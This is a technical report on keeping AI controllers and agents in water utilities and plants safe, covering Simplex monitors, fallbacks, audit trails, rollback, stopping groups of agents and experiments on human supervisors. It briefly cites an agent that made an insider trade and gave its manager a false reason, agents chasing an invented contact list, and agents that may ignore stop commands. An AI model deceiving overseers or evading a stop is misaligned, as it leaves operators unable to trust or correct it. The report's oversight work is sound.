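An engineer might round this down to 4.5 metres. In the worst case, the true level would then be 4.55 metres when the switch acts and 4.925 metres when the pumps reach full flow.

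Using the operator's seven minutes in the same formula instead of the monitor's half-minute gives an alarm level of 3.6 metres, which would leave just enough time to respond. A person can therefore still be a useful early barrier, but seven minutes is an estimate for someone who is free to respond. In the cloudburst described earlier, where one supervisor looks after 40 stations, the last station waits about three hours. At the worst-case rate, the water would rise 27 metres in that time, and building a tank deep enough to allow for that delay is impractical.

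### The Simplex architecture

The tank's switch is a simple case of run-time assurance, in which an independent monitor hands control to a trusted controller before the system crosses a safety limit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that this requires a backup and a switching condition as well as an alarm. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

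In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead. Controlling a machine is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command.

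Sha uses the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The theory distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones. From a recoverable state, the fallback can return the system to normal without it ever becoming unsafe. In the pumping station, every level below 5.0 metres is safe. But the water can rise 0.30 metres in the two minutes the pumps need, so only levels up to 4.7 metres are recoverable. At 4.9 metres the tank hasn't overflowed, but in the worst case nothing can prevent an overflow.

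At every step, the monitor predicts the worst state that the AI's next command could lead to before the monitor can act again. If that state is recoverable, the command goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback takes over. For the tank, subtracting half a minute's rise and the gauge error from 4.7 metres again gives 4.575 metres.

The proof of safety is short. The system starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor only allows commands that keep it in one. When the monitor first blocks a command, the system is still recoverable, so the fallback can keep it safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, which makes it attractive for neural networks, since proving anything about their behaviour is very hard.

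However, the proof depends on the model of the plant. If a storm raises the water by 0.20 metres a minute instead of 0.15, the switch at 4.5 metres comes too late and the tank can reach 5.05 metres. The gauge must also be accurate to within its stated error, because the monitor would never act if the gauge stuck at 3.0 metres. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple parts, which must run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed.

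Engineers can make the recoverable region smaller to be cautious, but then the fallback takes over more often and the plant loses some of the benefit of AI. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) argue that existing backup designs guarantee recovery only from a small region and without a deadline. They design backup controllers that guarantee recovery by a deadline from as large a region as they can.

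### Tests on learned controllers

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested what happens when the model of the controlled system is wrong. They used a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering commands and let a Simplex monitor respond.

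In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor looked one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.99 metres in all 4,000 runs. The real robot, whose wheels slip and motors respond late, broke the one-metre limit in every configuration at the same setting, and once strayed more than 11 metres. In a more realistic simulation, looking ten steps ahead had appeared to be enough, but the real robot still broke the limit three times at that setting. It stayed within the limit throughout only when the monitor looked 15 steps ahead.

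The team found the 15-step margin by trial, so it is supported by the tests and no longer by the proof. They then had a neural network steer the robot around an urban track while the monitor checked 12 steps ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres, and the fallback took over about once per run. These results show that the mechanism can work with a learned controller, but three runs are too few to reveal much about rare failures.

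Nesti and colleagues also departed from the theory. They acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the next state, but their pendulum monitor used only the current one. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That may be sensible for a pendulum, but a chemical plant would need the prediction.

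Shared sensors are another weakness, as when the AI and fallback described earlier rely on the same tank gauge. In a second experiment by Nesti and colleagues, a rover's neural network used a camera and a laser scanner, while the monitor relied on the scanner. The monitor was therefore unaffected by a dirty camera, but a faulty scanner could cause errors in both the network and the monitor. In the pumping station, the monitor should have its own gauge, preferably of a different type.

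Engineers can also test a learned controller before letting it run. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that either approves the controller, rejects it, or abstains and keeps a conventional one. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the conditions set out in a "deployment contract". In simulations of a paper mill and a standard chemical process, 4.4 per cent of the controllers the procedure approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative method.

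The mathematical guarantee is looser, limiting the chance of approving an unsafe controller to 10 per cent. It assumes that the new controller comes from the same population as those used to calibrate the test. Picking the best-looking of 50 trained controllers violates that assumption, although engineers normally choose this way. The guarantee also covers only the conditions in the contract. A plant that uses this procedure therefore still needs a monitor while the controller runs.

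### Handing over without a jolt or constant switching

Switching controllers suddenly can itself cause damage. If the AI is running a pump at 70 per cent and the fallback's first command is 40 per cent, the abrupt change in flow can send a pressure surge down the pipe. Engineers avoid this by having the idle fallback track the pump's actual speed.

Many conventional controllers calculate their output as K × e + I, where e is the current error, K is a fixed multiplier and I is a correction built up from past errors. While the AI controls the pump, the fallback keeps resetting I to the pump's actual speed minus K × e. If K × e is 10 percentage points and the pump runs at 70 per cent, I is 60. The fallback's first command is then 70 per cent, and it moves gradually from there to the speed it calculates on its own. Without this resetting, I would keep growing while the fallback had no control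 over the pump, and the pump's speed could jump sharply when the fallback took over.

In an emergency, a smooth start may be a mistake. If the AI has wrongly stopped the pumps, the fallback should not raise their output slowly from zero, because each extra minute of gradual start-up means the switch to the fallback must happen at a tank level 0.15 metres lower.

Engineers can also blend the two controllers' outputs, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues point out that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. For example, if the AI steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, averaging the two commands sends the vehicle straight into the post.

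Rapid switching back and forth, known as chattering, is a separate problem. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that it starts when the main controller repeatedly drives the system to the boundary and the safety filter pushes it back each time. Chattering wears out equipment, and Adhikary and Dey note that switching between controllers can cause temporary instability even when each controller is stable.

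The standard solution is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching to the fallback and back to the AI. Nesti and colleagues calculated an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control only when the index fell below 0.1. Likewise, the pumping station could switch to the fallback at 4.5 metres and return to the AI below 3.5 metres. It also makes sense to lock out the AI after, say, three switches in an hour until an engineer has found the cause.

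### When there is no safe state

A factory conveyor can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight or a sewer in a storm has to keep running. Switching off the sewer's pumps floods the pumping station, and closing the inlet sends sewage back into the streets.

The fallback may also be too weak. The calculation for the tank was based on pumps that could at least keep up with the inflow once they were running. If they can offset only 0.10 of the 0.15 metres a minute, the water keeps rising by 0.05 metres a minute. From 4.925 metres, the tank overflows 90 seconds later. Lowering the switch level delays the overflow, but in a long enough storm no level prevents it. To prepare for such a storm, the city has to empty tanks before the rain, install bigger pumps or choose in advance where a spill would do the least harm.

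The safe fallback sometimes depends on the situation. A delivery robot that normally stops when in doubt should not stop on a level crossing. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) uses a library of fallback manoeuvres. The software simulates each manoeuvre a short way ahead and picks a workable one. It ran in real time on a wheeled robot and a small drone, but how to build a library that covers enough situations remains an open problem.

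### Safety shutdown and the standards

If a plant has a safe state, a separate shutdown system can force the plant into it. Suppose the tank holds an industrial chemical, and a float switch can close the inlet valve within 30 seconds. Allowing for the same 0.05 metres of sensor error, the switch has to act by 4.875 metres. But a fallback set at 4.5 metres may let the level reach 4.925 metres before the pumps catch up, so the shutdown could stop production while the fallback was still working properly. Lowering the fallback's threshold to 4.35 metres gives each layer time to act before the next one does.

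The shutdown system should share as little as possible with the AI and the fallback. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main common-cause concern in digital controls at nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. A simple float switch and relay guard against such a fault better than a second copy of the monitor.

Two international standards set out how engineers should design such systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10 demands, and a SIL 2 function less than once in 100.

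Neither standard was written for learned controllers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 affects AI indirectly, by requiring safety functions to be sufficiently independent of the ordinary control system. It also lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection by the ordinary control system. An AI controller and its software fallback would normally fall under that limit, so a plant that needs a larger reduction has to get it from other layers of protection.

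ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, deals with AI directly but offers guidance rather than requirements. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, one option it gives is to put non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, as in the pumping station. *GURU* describes a similar preference at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in a 2024 assessment expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. Sharma and Pursiainen also describe a companion specification to the ISO/IEC report, ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, which covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can do so.

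## How AI decisions are audited and undone

A fallback stops an AI system from making new mistakes, but someone still has to find and correct the earlier ones. Suppose a water utility uses an AI agent to turn reports of leaks and faults into about 2,000 work orders a day for repair crews. The agent runs on a vendor-hosted LLM. All figures for this utility are illustrative.

### What an audit trail must contain

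To reconstruct one work order, a reviewer needs at least the following:

| Part of the record | Example for one work order |
|---|---|
| Identity of the AI | Dispatch agent 7, started by planning agent 2 on behalf of the night supervisor |
| Model and configuration | Model name and version, prompt version 14, settings |
| Inputs | Leak report received at 02:10; list of free crews as it stood at 02:11 |
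| Output | Crew 12, low priority, 09:00 tomorrow |
| Rules and human approvals | Passed the working-hours rule; supervisor approved at 02:14 |
| Resulting action | Crew 12 accepted at 02:15 and reached the site at 09:20 |

An agent's ID has to be specific. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a separate ID for each running copy of an agent, tied to a named person who is responsible for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the chain of delegation at the time the agent acted. Even then, an ID only shows whose credentials the software used, which is why the logs of the hijacked purchasing agent looked normal.

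*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a checkpoint that allows an AI agent's request, refuses it or refers it to a person. The checkpoint stores the input, the result of every rule, the version of the rules and a unique number that links the request to its record. Requiring a record before every decision suits payments well. But a pump controller that stopped whenever its log server failed could flood the street, so it needs to store its records locally until the server is back.

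Evidence of the action resulting from an AI decision should come from a source the AI can't alter. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, gives a fictional example in which the agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800, because the broker filled only part of the last order. In a pumping station, the current drawn by the motor serves the same purpose as the broker's statement, while the start command shows only that the AI told the pump to start.

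An agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence of why it acted. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, an agent made an insider trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between replaying a decision using its recorded inputs and asking a model afterwards why it acted, which may produce an invented answer. Reviewers can still use an explanation to decide where to look first.

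Ren and colleagues list five elements that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the model version and configuration, the link between the order and the intention behind it, and any human intervention. The studies they surveyed recorded at most three of the five. Most of the systems studied were research systems, so a company's own logs may be better, but nobody in this literature has demonstrated a complete record.

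Even good logs may not show what caused a failure. On a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, the best method that Ren and colleagues cite identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Someone also has to be responsible for the logs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers should build the logging, and the companies that use agents should configure and protect it. Where agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the audit trail coherent. Full inputs can be too large or too confidential to store forever, and some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs, so the utility has to decide in advance what to keep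 and for how long.

### What a hosted model takes away

An engineer who runs a model on the utility's own server can keep an exact copy of it, but the vendor of a hosted model can change the software without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023, with no change of version. Such a fall can occur without any loss of programming ability. If a model starts adding formatting marks around its code, any program that runs the output directly will fail. For embedded AI, that can do as much damage as a real loss of ability.

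Vendors also make mistakes. The same paper describes Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Two work orders issued in the same minute could therefore have come from systems that behaved differently, even though a customer's log would have shown the same model name for both.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test system that records both the model name a researcher requests and the name the provider reports. This takes little effort and catches some substitutions, but it still relies on the provider's report. Outsiders can check for changes themselves if the provider reveals the probabilities the model assigns to its next word or word fragment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used those probabilities to check 189 hosted models and services every hour for more than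 four months. The method flagged 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. It may have missed others because the researchers set a strict threshold, and they had no list of real changes to compare with. A flag also doesn't show whether the change matters for dispatching repair crews.

Unannounced model changes make replays harder to interpret. In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 per cent of the time. If a replayed work order comes out differently, the cause may be ordinary randomness or a new model version. Repeating the replay helps the reviewer distinguish the two. A model that normally gives the same answer 90 per cent of the time should differ about twice in 20 replays, so ten differences would be strong evidence that something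 has changed. But the reviewer only knows the normal rate if someone measured it before the incident.

The utility can run the same set of its old leak reports through the model every day and apply the cumulative-sum test to the results. It can also ask the vendor to provide a model version that does not change and to give notice before withdrawing it.

### How many decisions to review

Nobody can reconstruct 2,000 work orders a day, so reviewers take a sample. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

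(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean reviews, the utility can claim an error rate below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean reviews, which would take 100 staff hours at two minutes each.

If reviewers find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs roughly 4,750 reviews with no more than one error. The utility should choose the number of reviews beforehand, because reviewers who restart the count after each error will eventually get a clean run from almost any system.

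The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 70 per cent, the bound becomes 3/(0.7n) and the claim needs about 4,300 clean reviews. That assumption is generous, since people who supervised a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* missed defects despite running tests. The utility could estimate the real catch rate by mixing known errors into the sample.

Clustered errors are a more serious problem. Suppose reviewers save time by picking 30 days and checking 100 orders from each. If a bad map file spoils every order on some days and none on others, the 3,000 reviews tell them about as much as 30. The upper bound is then nearly 10 per cent instead of 0.1. For less extreme clustering, statisticians divide n by

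1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of reviews per cluster and r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With m = 100 and r = 0.1, the 3,000 reviews count as about 275, and the bound is 1.1 per cent.

A random sample of orders from the whole year supports a claim about that year, but not about the next year if conditions change. It can also miss a weakness in rare conditions. If 1 per cent of orders arise during storms, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are correct, the error rate in storms could be almost 10 per cent. A utility that cares most about storms has to sample storm orders separately, and may need several years to collect enough.

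Each time an AI model is changed, reviews of its earlier decisions become weaker evidence of how it performs now. Reviewers can start a new count of reviews if the vendor announces the update, but otherwise they may be combining reviews of two different models.

### Releasing a model in stages

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad model version by giving it real work gradually. They first run it in shadow mode, where the new model receives every leak report and proposes a work order, but crews still receive the old model's orders. Engineers compare the two models' orders and investigate the disagreements.

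Shadow mode works well for forecasts, which don't change what they predict. It is weaker for controllers. If a new pump controller would have emptied a tank at noon but the old one left it full, the new controller's afternoon proposals are based on a full tank that it would not have had. Engineers need a simulation or a limited live trial to see the effects of its decisions.

The next step is a limited release. If the new dispatch model handles 5 per cent of orders, it issues 100 a day. A fault that spoils one in 20 of these orders has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within the first 59. A fault that spoils one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 orders, or 30 days, to reach the same chance of appearing. A release that lasts one afternoon can therefore catch common faults but will probably miss rare ones.

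An automatic halt needs a signal that arrives quickly, such as crews sending orders back. Suppose crews normally return 2 per cent of orders, and the software halts the release of a new model if they return seven or more out of 100 orders in a day. Chance alone would halt a sound model about once in 250 days. A model that raised returns to 10 per cent would have about an 88 per cent chance of being halted on the first day. But crews won't send back an order that looks sensible and leaves a dangerous leak until Thursday, so this halt would miss the most harmful errors.

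After a halt, the software is rolled back to the last good version. That version must still exist and be able to read any data the new one has written to the database. Engineers should rehearse the rollback, because CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had faulty files spread quickly around the world, and an attempted rollback at the trading firm Knight Capital made its losses worse.

### Five things to undo

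Suppose a fault gets through these stages and the dispatch model assigns the wrong priority to every order for five days. Engineers replace the model in five minutes, but by then it has issued 10,000 work orders, and each takes a clerk four minutes to correct. Correcting them all takes about 667 staff hours, or nearly ten working days for ten clerks who each manage seven hours a day. The crews could carry out all the faulty orders in five days. The utility should therefore first suspend every order that isn't obviously urgent, and then correct the ones with the earliest dates.

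This calculation assumes that the utility knows which orders are wrong. If the log doesn't contain the model version and the fault could have begun at any time in the past 30 days, there are 60,000 orders to check. At one minute each, checking alone takes 1,000 hours. A script might correct the priorities much faster, but it is another automated change that needs testing. If reviewers check 300 of the script's corrections and find no mistakes, up to 1 per cent of all its corrections, or 100 orders, could still be wrong.

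Replacing a faulty model can leave errors in the stored data. For example, an agent may have wrongly recorded that a valve is closed, and the replacement model then reads that record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a real case from mid-2025, when four AI agents were organising an event. One invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

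Restoring a backup from before the fault would remove the bad data, but also every correct record made since. To remove only the bad data, reviewers need to know which later decisions were based on it, so the log must record when an agent reads from its memory as well as when it writes to it. Finding every decision that a corrupted input affected is an unsolved problem, according to Ren and colleagues.

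Some decisions have already reached people outside the company. The utility may have hired contractors, ordered parts and promised customers a date. It can't cancel these commitments on its own, and a dispute may end in court. If the utility waited briefly before sending orders out, it could reverse more mistakes, but repairs would be slower.

Physical effects usually have to be corrected with a new action rather than reversed. If a crew has dug up the wrong street, another crew has to fill the hole. If a leak ran for five days because the AI system gave it a low priority, the utility has to inspect the ground beneath the road for washed-out soil. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

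Staff skills take the longest to restore. An engineer can switch a utility back to manual dispatch in a minute, but a new dispatcher may need months to learn which crews can repair an old cast-iron main. Even if overseeing AI doesn't erode anyone's skills, the utility loses those skills when experienced dispatchers leave and nobody replaces them.

### Stopping a group of agents

Agents that can start other agents are harder to stop. If a planning agent starts 20 dispatch agents, and each of those starts 20 more to check maps and stock, stopping the planner leaves 420 agents running. These orphaned sub-agents may keep working without anyone watching them.

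*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each agent pass a stop command on to every agent it started. A crashed agent can't pass the command on, so the framework adds time limits, after which agents shut down by themselves, and caps on how many agents can run at once. If 420 agents each make one request every five seconds, a 15-minute limit still allows up to 75,600 requests. Capping the number of agents at 50 lowers that maximum to 9,000.

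Very short time limits interrupt legitimate work, perhaps after an agent has ordered a part but before it has recorded the order. An alternative is to make each agent renew its permission with a central service every minute, so that agents can continue for at most a minute after an operator withdraws permission. The software that carries out the agents' requests has to enforce this limit, because a faulty agent might ignore an instruction to stop.

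OpenAI has built a central stop for the models on its research computers, one of the safeguards described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the stop halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 420 agents could make 2,940 requests in that time, or about 28,000 in total if a person first takes five minutes to read the alert and decide. The 35-second figure covers only the time after the decision, and it comes from OpenAI's own account of its system.

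OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. That is a good default for research jobs, which can wait, but pumps in a storm should switch to the fallback controller if they lose the central service. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that when an emergency stop depends on triggering events, someone has to specify those events in advance, and agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. Human operators therefore need the authority to stop agents on suspicion alone.

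### Why going back gets more expensive

In the dispatch model's first month, the utility could return to manual work fairly easily, because the dispatchers would still be there and few other systems would depend on the model. Five years later, the software that orders parts, plans shifts and writes to customers may need the model's output in a particular format. To remove the model, the utility would then have to rebuild those connections and hire dispatchers.

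Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, expect AI to gradually displace human labour across critical infrastructure, leaving fewer chances to intervene or go back. They want safeguards in place before it becomes "prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems". They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator could therefore lose its AI in the same blackout it needs the AI to manage.

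The comparison with the internet persuasively shows that protection is hard to add later. It is less clear that utilities should have stayed offline or paid to keep a complete offline alternative. A full manual alternative to the dispatch model would be expensive. At three minutes an order, 2,000 orders take 100 staff hours a day, or about 15 dispatchers. If each costs $60,000 a year, the utility pays $900,000 annually. If the model fails for one week every five years, the utility pays $4.5 million for each week it needs the manual alternative, and the dispatchers would have nothing to do for much of the remaining time. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that oversight of agents in general can cost enough to undermine the reason for using them.

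It is easier to defend keeping only enough dispatchers to handle urgent orders by hand. If a quarter of the orders are urgent, four dispatchers could handle them while the rest wait, at a cost of $240,000 a year. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving a proportion of decisions for people, which would give the four dispatchers useful work and regular practice. The utility would still need to switch the agent off for a day occasionally, preferably in wet weather, to find out whether four are enough.

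## Experiments on people supervising automation and AI

An experiment can present the same fault to many people and change one condition at a time, such as their training or how a screen presents the AI's advice. Switching an AI agent off for a day shows an employer only how one team copes that day. Many of the clearest measurements come from older experiments on conventional automation, which researchers have recently begun to repeat with AI.

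### Performance before and after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the expert system failed, people had to make the decisions themselves, and those with less awareness of the situation took longer. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working on a problem to receiving an answer. If they are right, a supervisor can lose track of the process even while watching the screen constantly.

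In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed routine tasks better and had a lower workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and were less aware of what the system was doing. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect was greatest when the automation chose an action as well as analysing information. This is a reason to automate the analysis but leave the decision to a person.

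The 18 experiments provide limited evidence. Only nine of them measured how people performed after a breakdown, and all but four used students. The meta-analysis compared rankings, so it indicates that performance fell but not by how much.

### Missed alarms and false diagnoses

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system to measure how often a supervisor will overlook a particular fault. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings. Each reading appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, so the computer could log which readings each student opened. The students had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

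The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. About half also saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and training with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
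| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

Training with missed faults clearly improved detection, although the groups were tiny. The percentages for the first missed fault match eight out of ten students failing to notice it after a warning alone, and two out of eleven after training. With so few students, the true rate after a warning alone could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. The untrained students also learned nearly as much from one missed fault during the test as the others had learned from training, but in a real plant, missing that fault could flood a street.

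The training did not protect students from the false diagnosis, and about three-quarters of each group ordered the wrong repair. During earlier faults, students who rejected the diagnosis had typically checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent among those who accepted it. But a fifth of the students who made the mistake had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. Bainbridge had similarly noticed operators writing down readings without taking them in.

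In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, participants experienced false diagnoses during training instead. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed rather than the aid as a whole. Drills at a pumping station would therefore need to include a tank whose level rises without setting off an alarm and an alarm that identifies the wrong pump as faulty.

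*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Bahner and colleagues' results agree about instructions, since a warning alone left most students unprepared for the first missed fault. Training with deliberate faults goes beyond simple practice, though, and it did work for missed alarms. It is less certain that the benefit lasts, because the students trained and took the test in the same session.

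The review also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for someone who supervises 40 stations.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Experiments on students may not predict how trained operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of automation. Contrary to the theory, their awareness increased with more automation. The experiment did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

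Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation was a computer system that guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. The failure was a valve that did not close, and the computer system kept working. It is unsurprising that a working tool for managing faults doesn't make people worse at managing them. To test the lumberjack effect, the tool would have needed to suggest a wrong step or suddenly become unavailable.

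They also objected to the way Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. The crews judged how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. In their own ratings, the crews did report more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a moderate effect, and the researchers did not measure routine performance.

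The objection about the working tool is convincing, but the experiment is still useful. Pumps and valves fail too, and the experiment found no sign that automation makes crews worse at handling those failures. It doesn't show what licensed operators do when a normally reliable tool gives them wrong information, which is the more important question for AI. The meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues can't answer that question either because, as they acknowledge, it lacked real operators in complex workplaces.

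Displays that explain what automation is doing have had mixed results. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that these displays helped people work with automation that controlled individual components, but they did not find the same benefit in an experiment with automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. An AI agent is more like the procedural kind, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents.

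### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested AI advice in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. The 47 participants dealt with three problems, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed. In another, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. The hardest was a cooling fault that set off an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague could repair the fault on site.

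All participants had written procedures on a screen. About half also had an AI system that predicted a failure before the alarm, named its cause and recommended an exact setting. These participants entered the setting by hand, so the system was only advisory. A box on the screen blinked whenever the advice changed.

Participants with AI reacted sooner, recovered from alarms faster and kept closer to the prescribed settings. They also reported a lower workload and more awareness of the situation. But the plant ended up in a safe state about as often without the AI. During the alarm flood, participants had difficulty following the AI's recommendations precisely.

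Eye-tracking recordings showed that people using the AI looked mostly at its suggestions and less at the procedures. This saves time when the advice is right, but may make them less likely to notice when wrong advice contradicts the procedures. The experiment couldn't measure that risk because the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as ideal and counted departures from them as human error.

Abbas and colleagues also cite an experiment on nuclear plants, in which 32 graduate students used a tool that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The tool reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent. The students had backgrounds similar to those of new plant operators but had not worked as operators.

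*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested two simpler kinds of help, alarm filtering and on-screen procedures, in a larger experiment with the same formaldehyde simulator. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Many of them were probably also in the 2024 study, so the two studies are not independent. One group saw every alarm, while another had the less important ones filtered out. In the alarm flood, the group with filtered alarms made fewer errors and kept the reactor under control for longer. Without a flood, the two groups performed much alike. Moving the procedures from paper to a screen also made little difference.

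The researchers ran 31 statistical tests to compare filtered with unfiltered alarms. Seven gave a significant result, when chance alone would produce one or two, and five of the seven came from the alarm flood. One of those five favoured the group without filtering, which adjusted the cooling more accurately. The evidence for filtering is encouraging but modest. A plant with a limited budget might still try filtering before AI advice, since it seemed to help during the alarm flood, when the AI was hardest to follow.

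Amazu and colleagues also want to use ordinary control-room logs to predict when an operator is about to make a mistake. In an earlier study they cite, software estimated operators' workload from speech and system data. It was right 72 per cent of the time on average when trained on a single operator and 61 per cent for a crew, so it would produce false alarms itself.

### Approving an AI's answer

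People who supervise an automated system often see its finished answer and can only approve or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff can validate or modify its assessment, but they aren't asked for their own judgement first. They agree with the system 96.8 per cent of the time, even though only 18 per cent of its positive predictions prove correct. The approval step therefore changes very few results, but these figures alone don't prove that staff are careless, because most assessments may be low-risk ones that need no change.

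Telling people that the AI can be wrong does not help much while they are using it. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. The simulated AI gave wrong advice whenever 60 per cent of the cells were dark. Its advice was right for the equally difficult reverse pattern, with 60 per cent light cells. The participants made these errors:

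| | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on the reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with a warning | 32% | 5% |
| AI advice without a warning | 35% | 3% |
| No AI advice | 4% | 13% |

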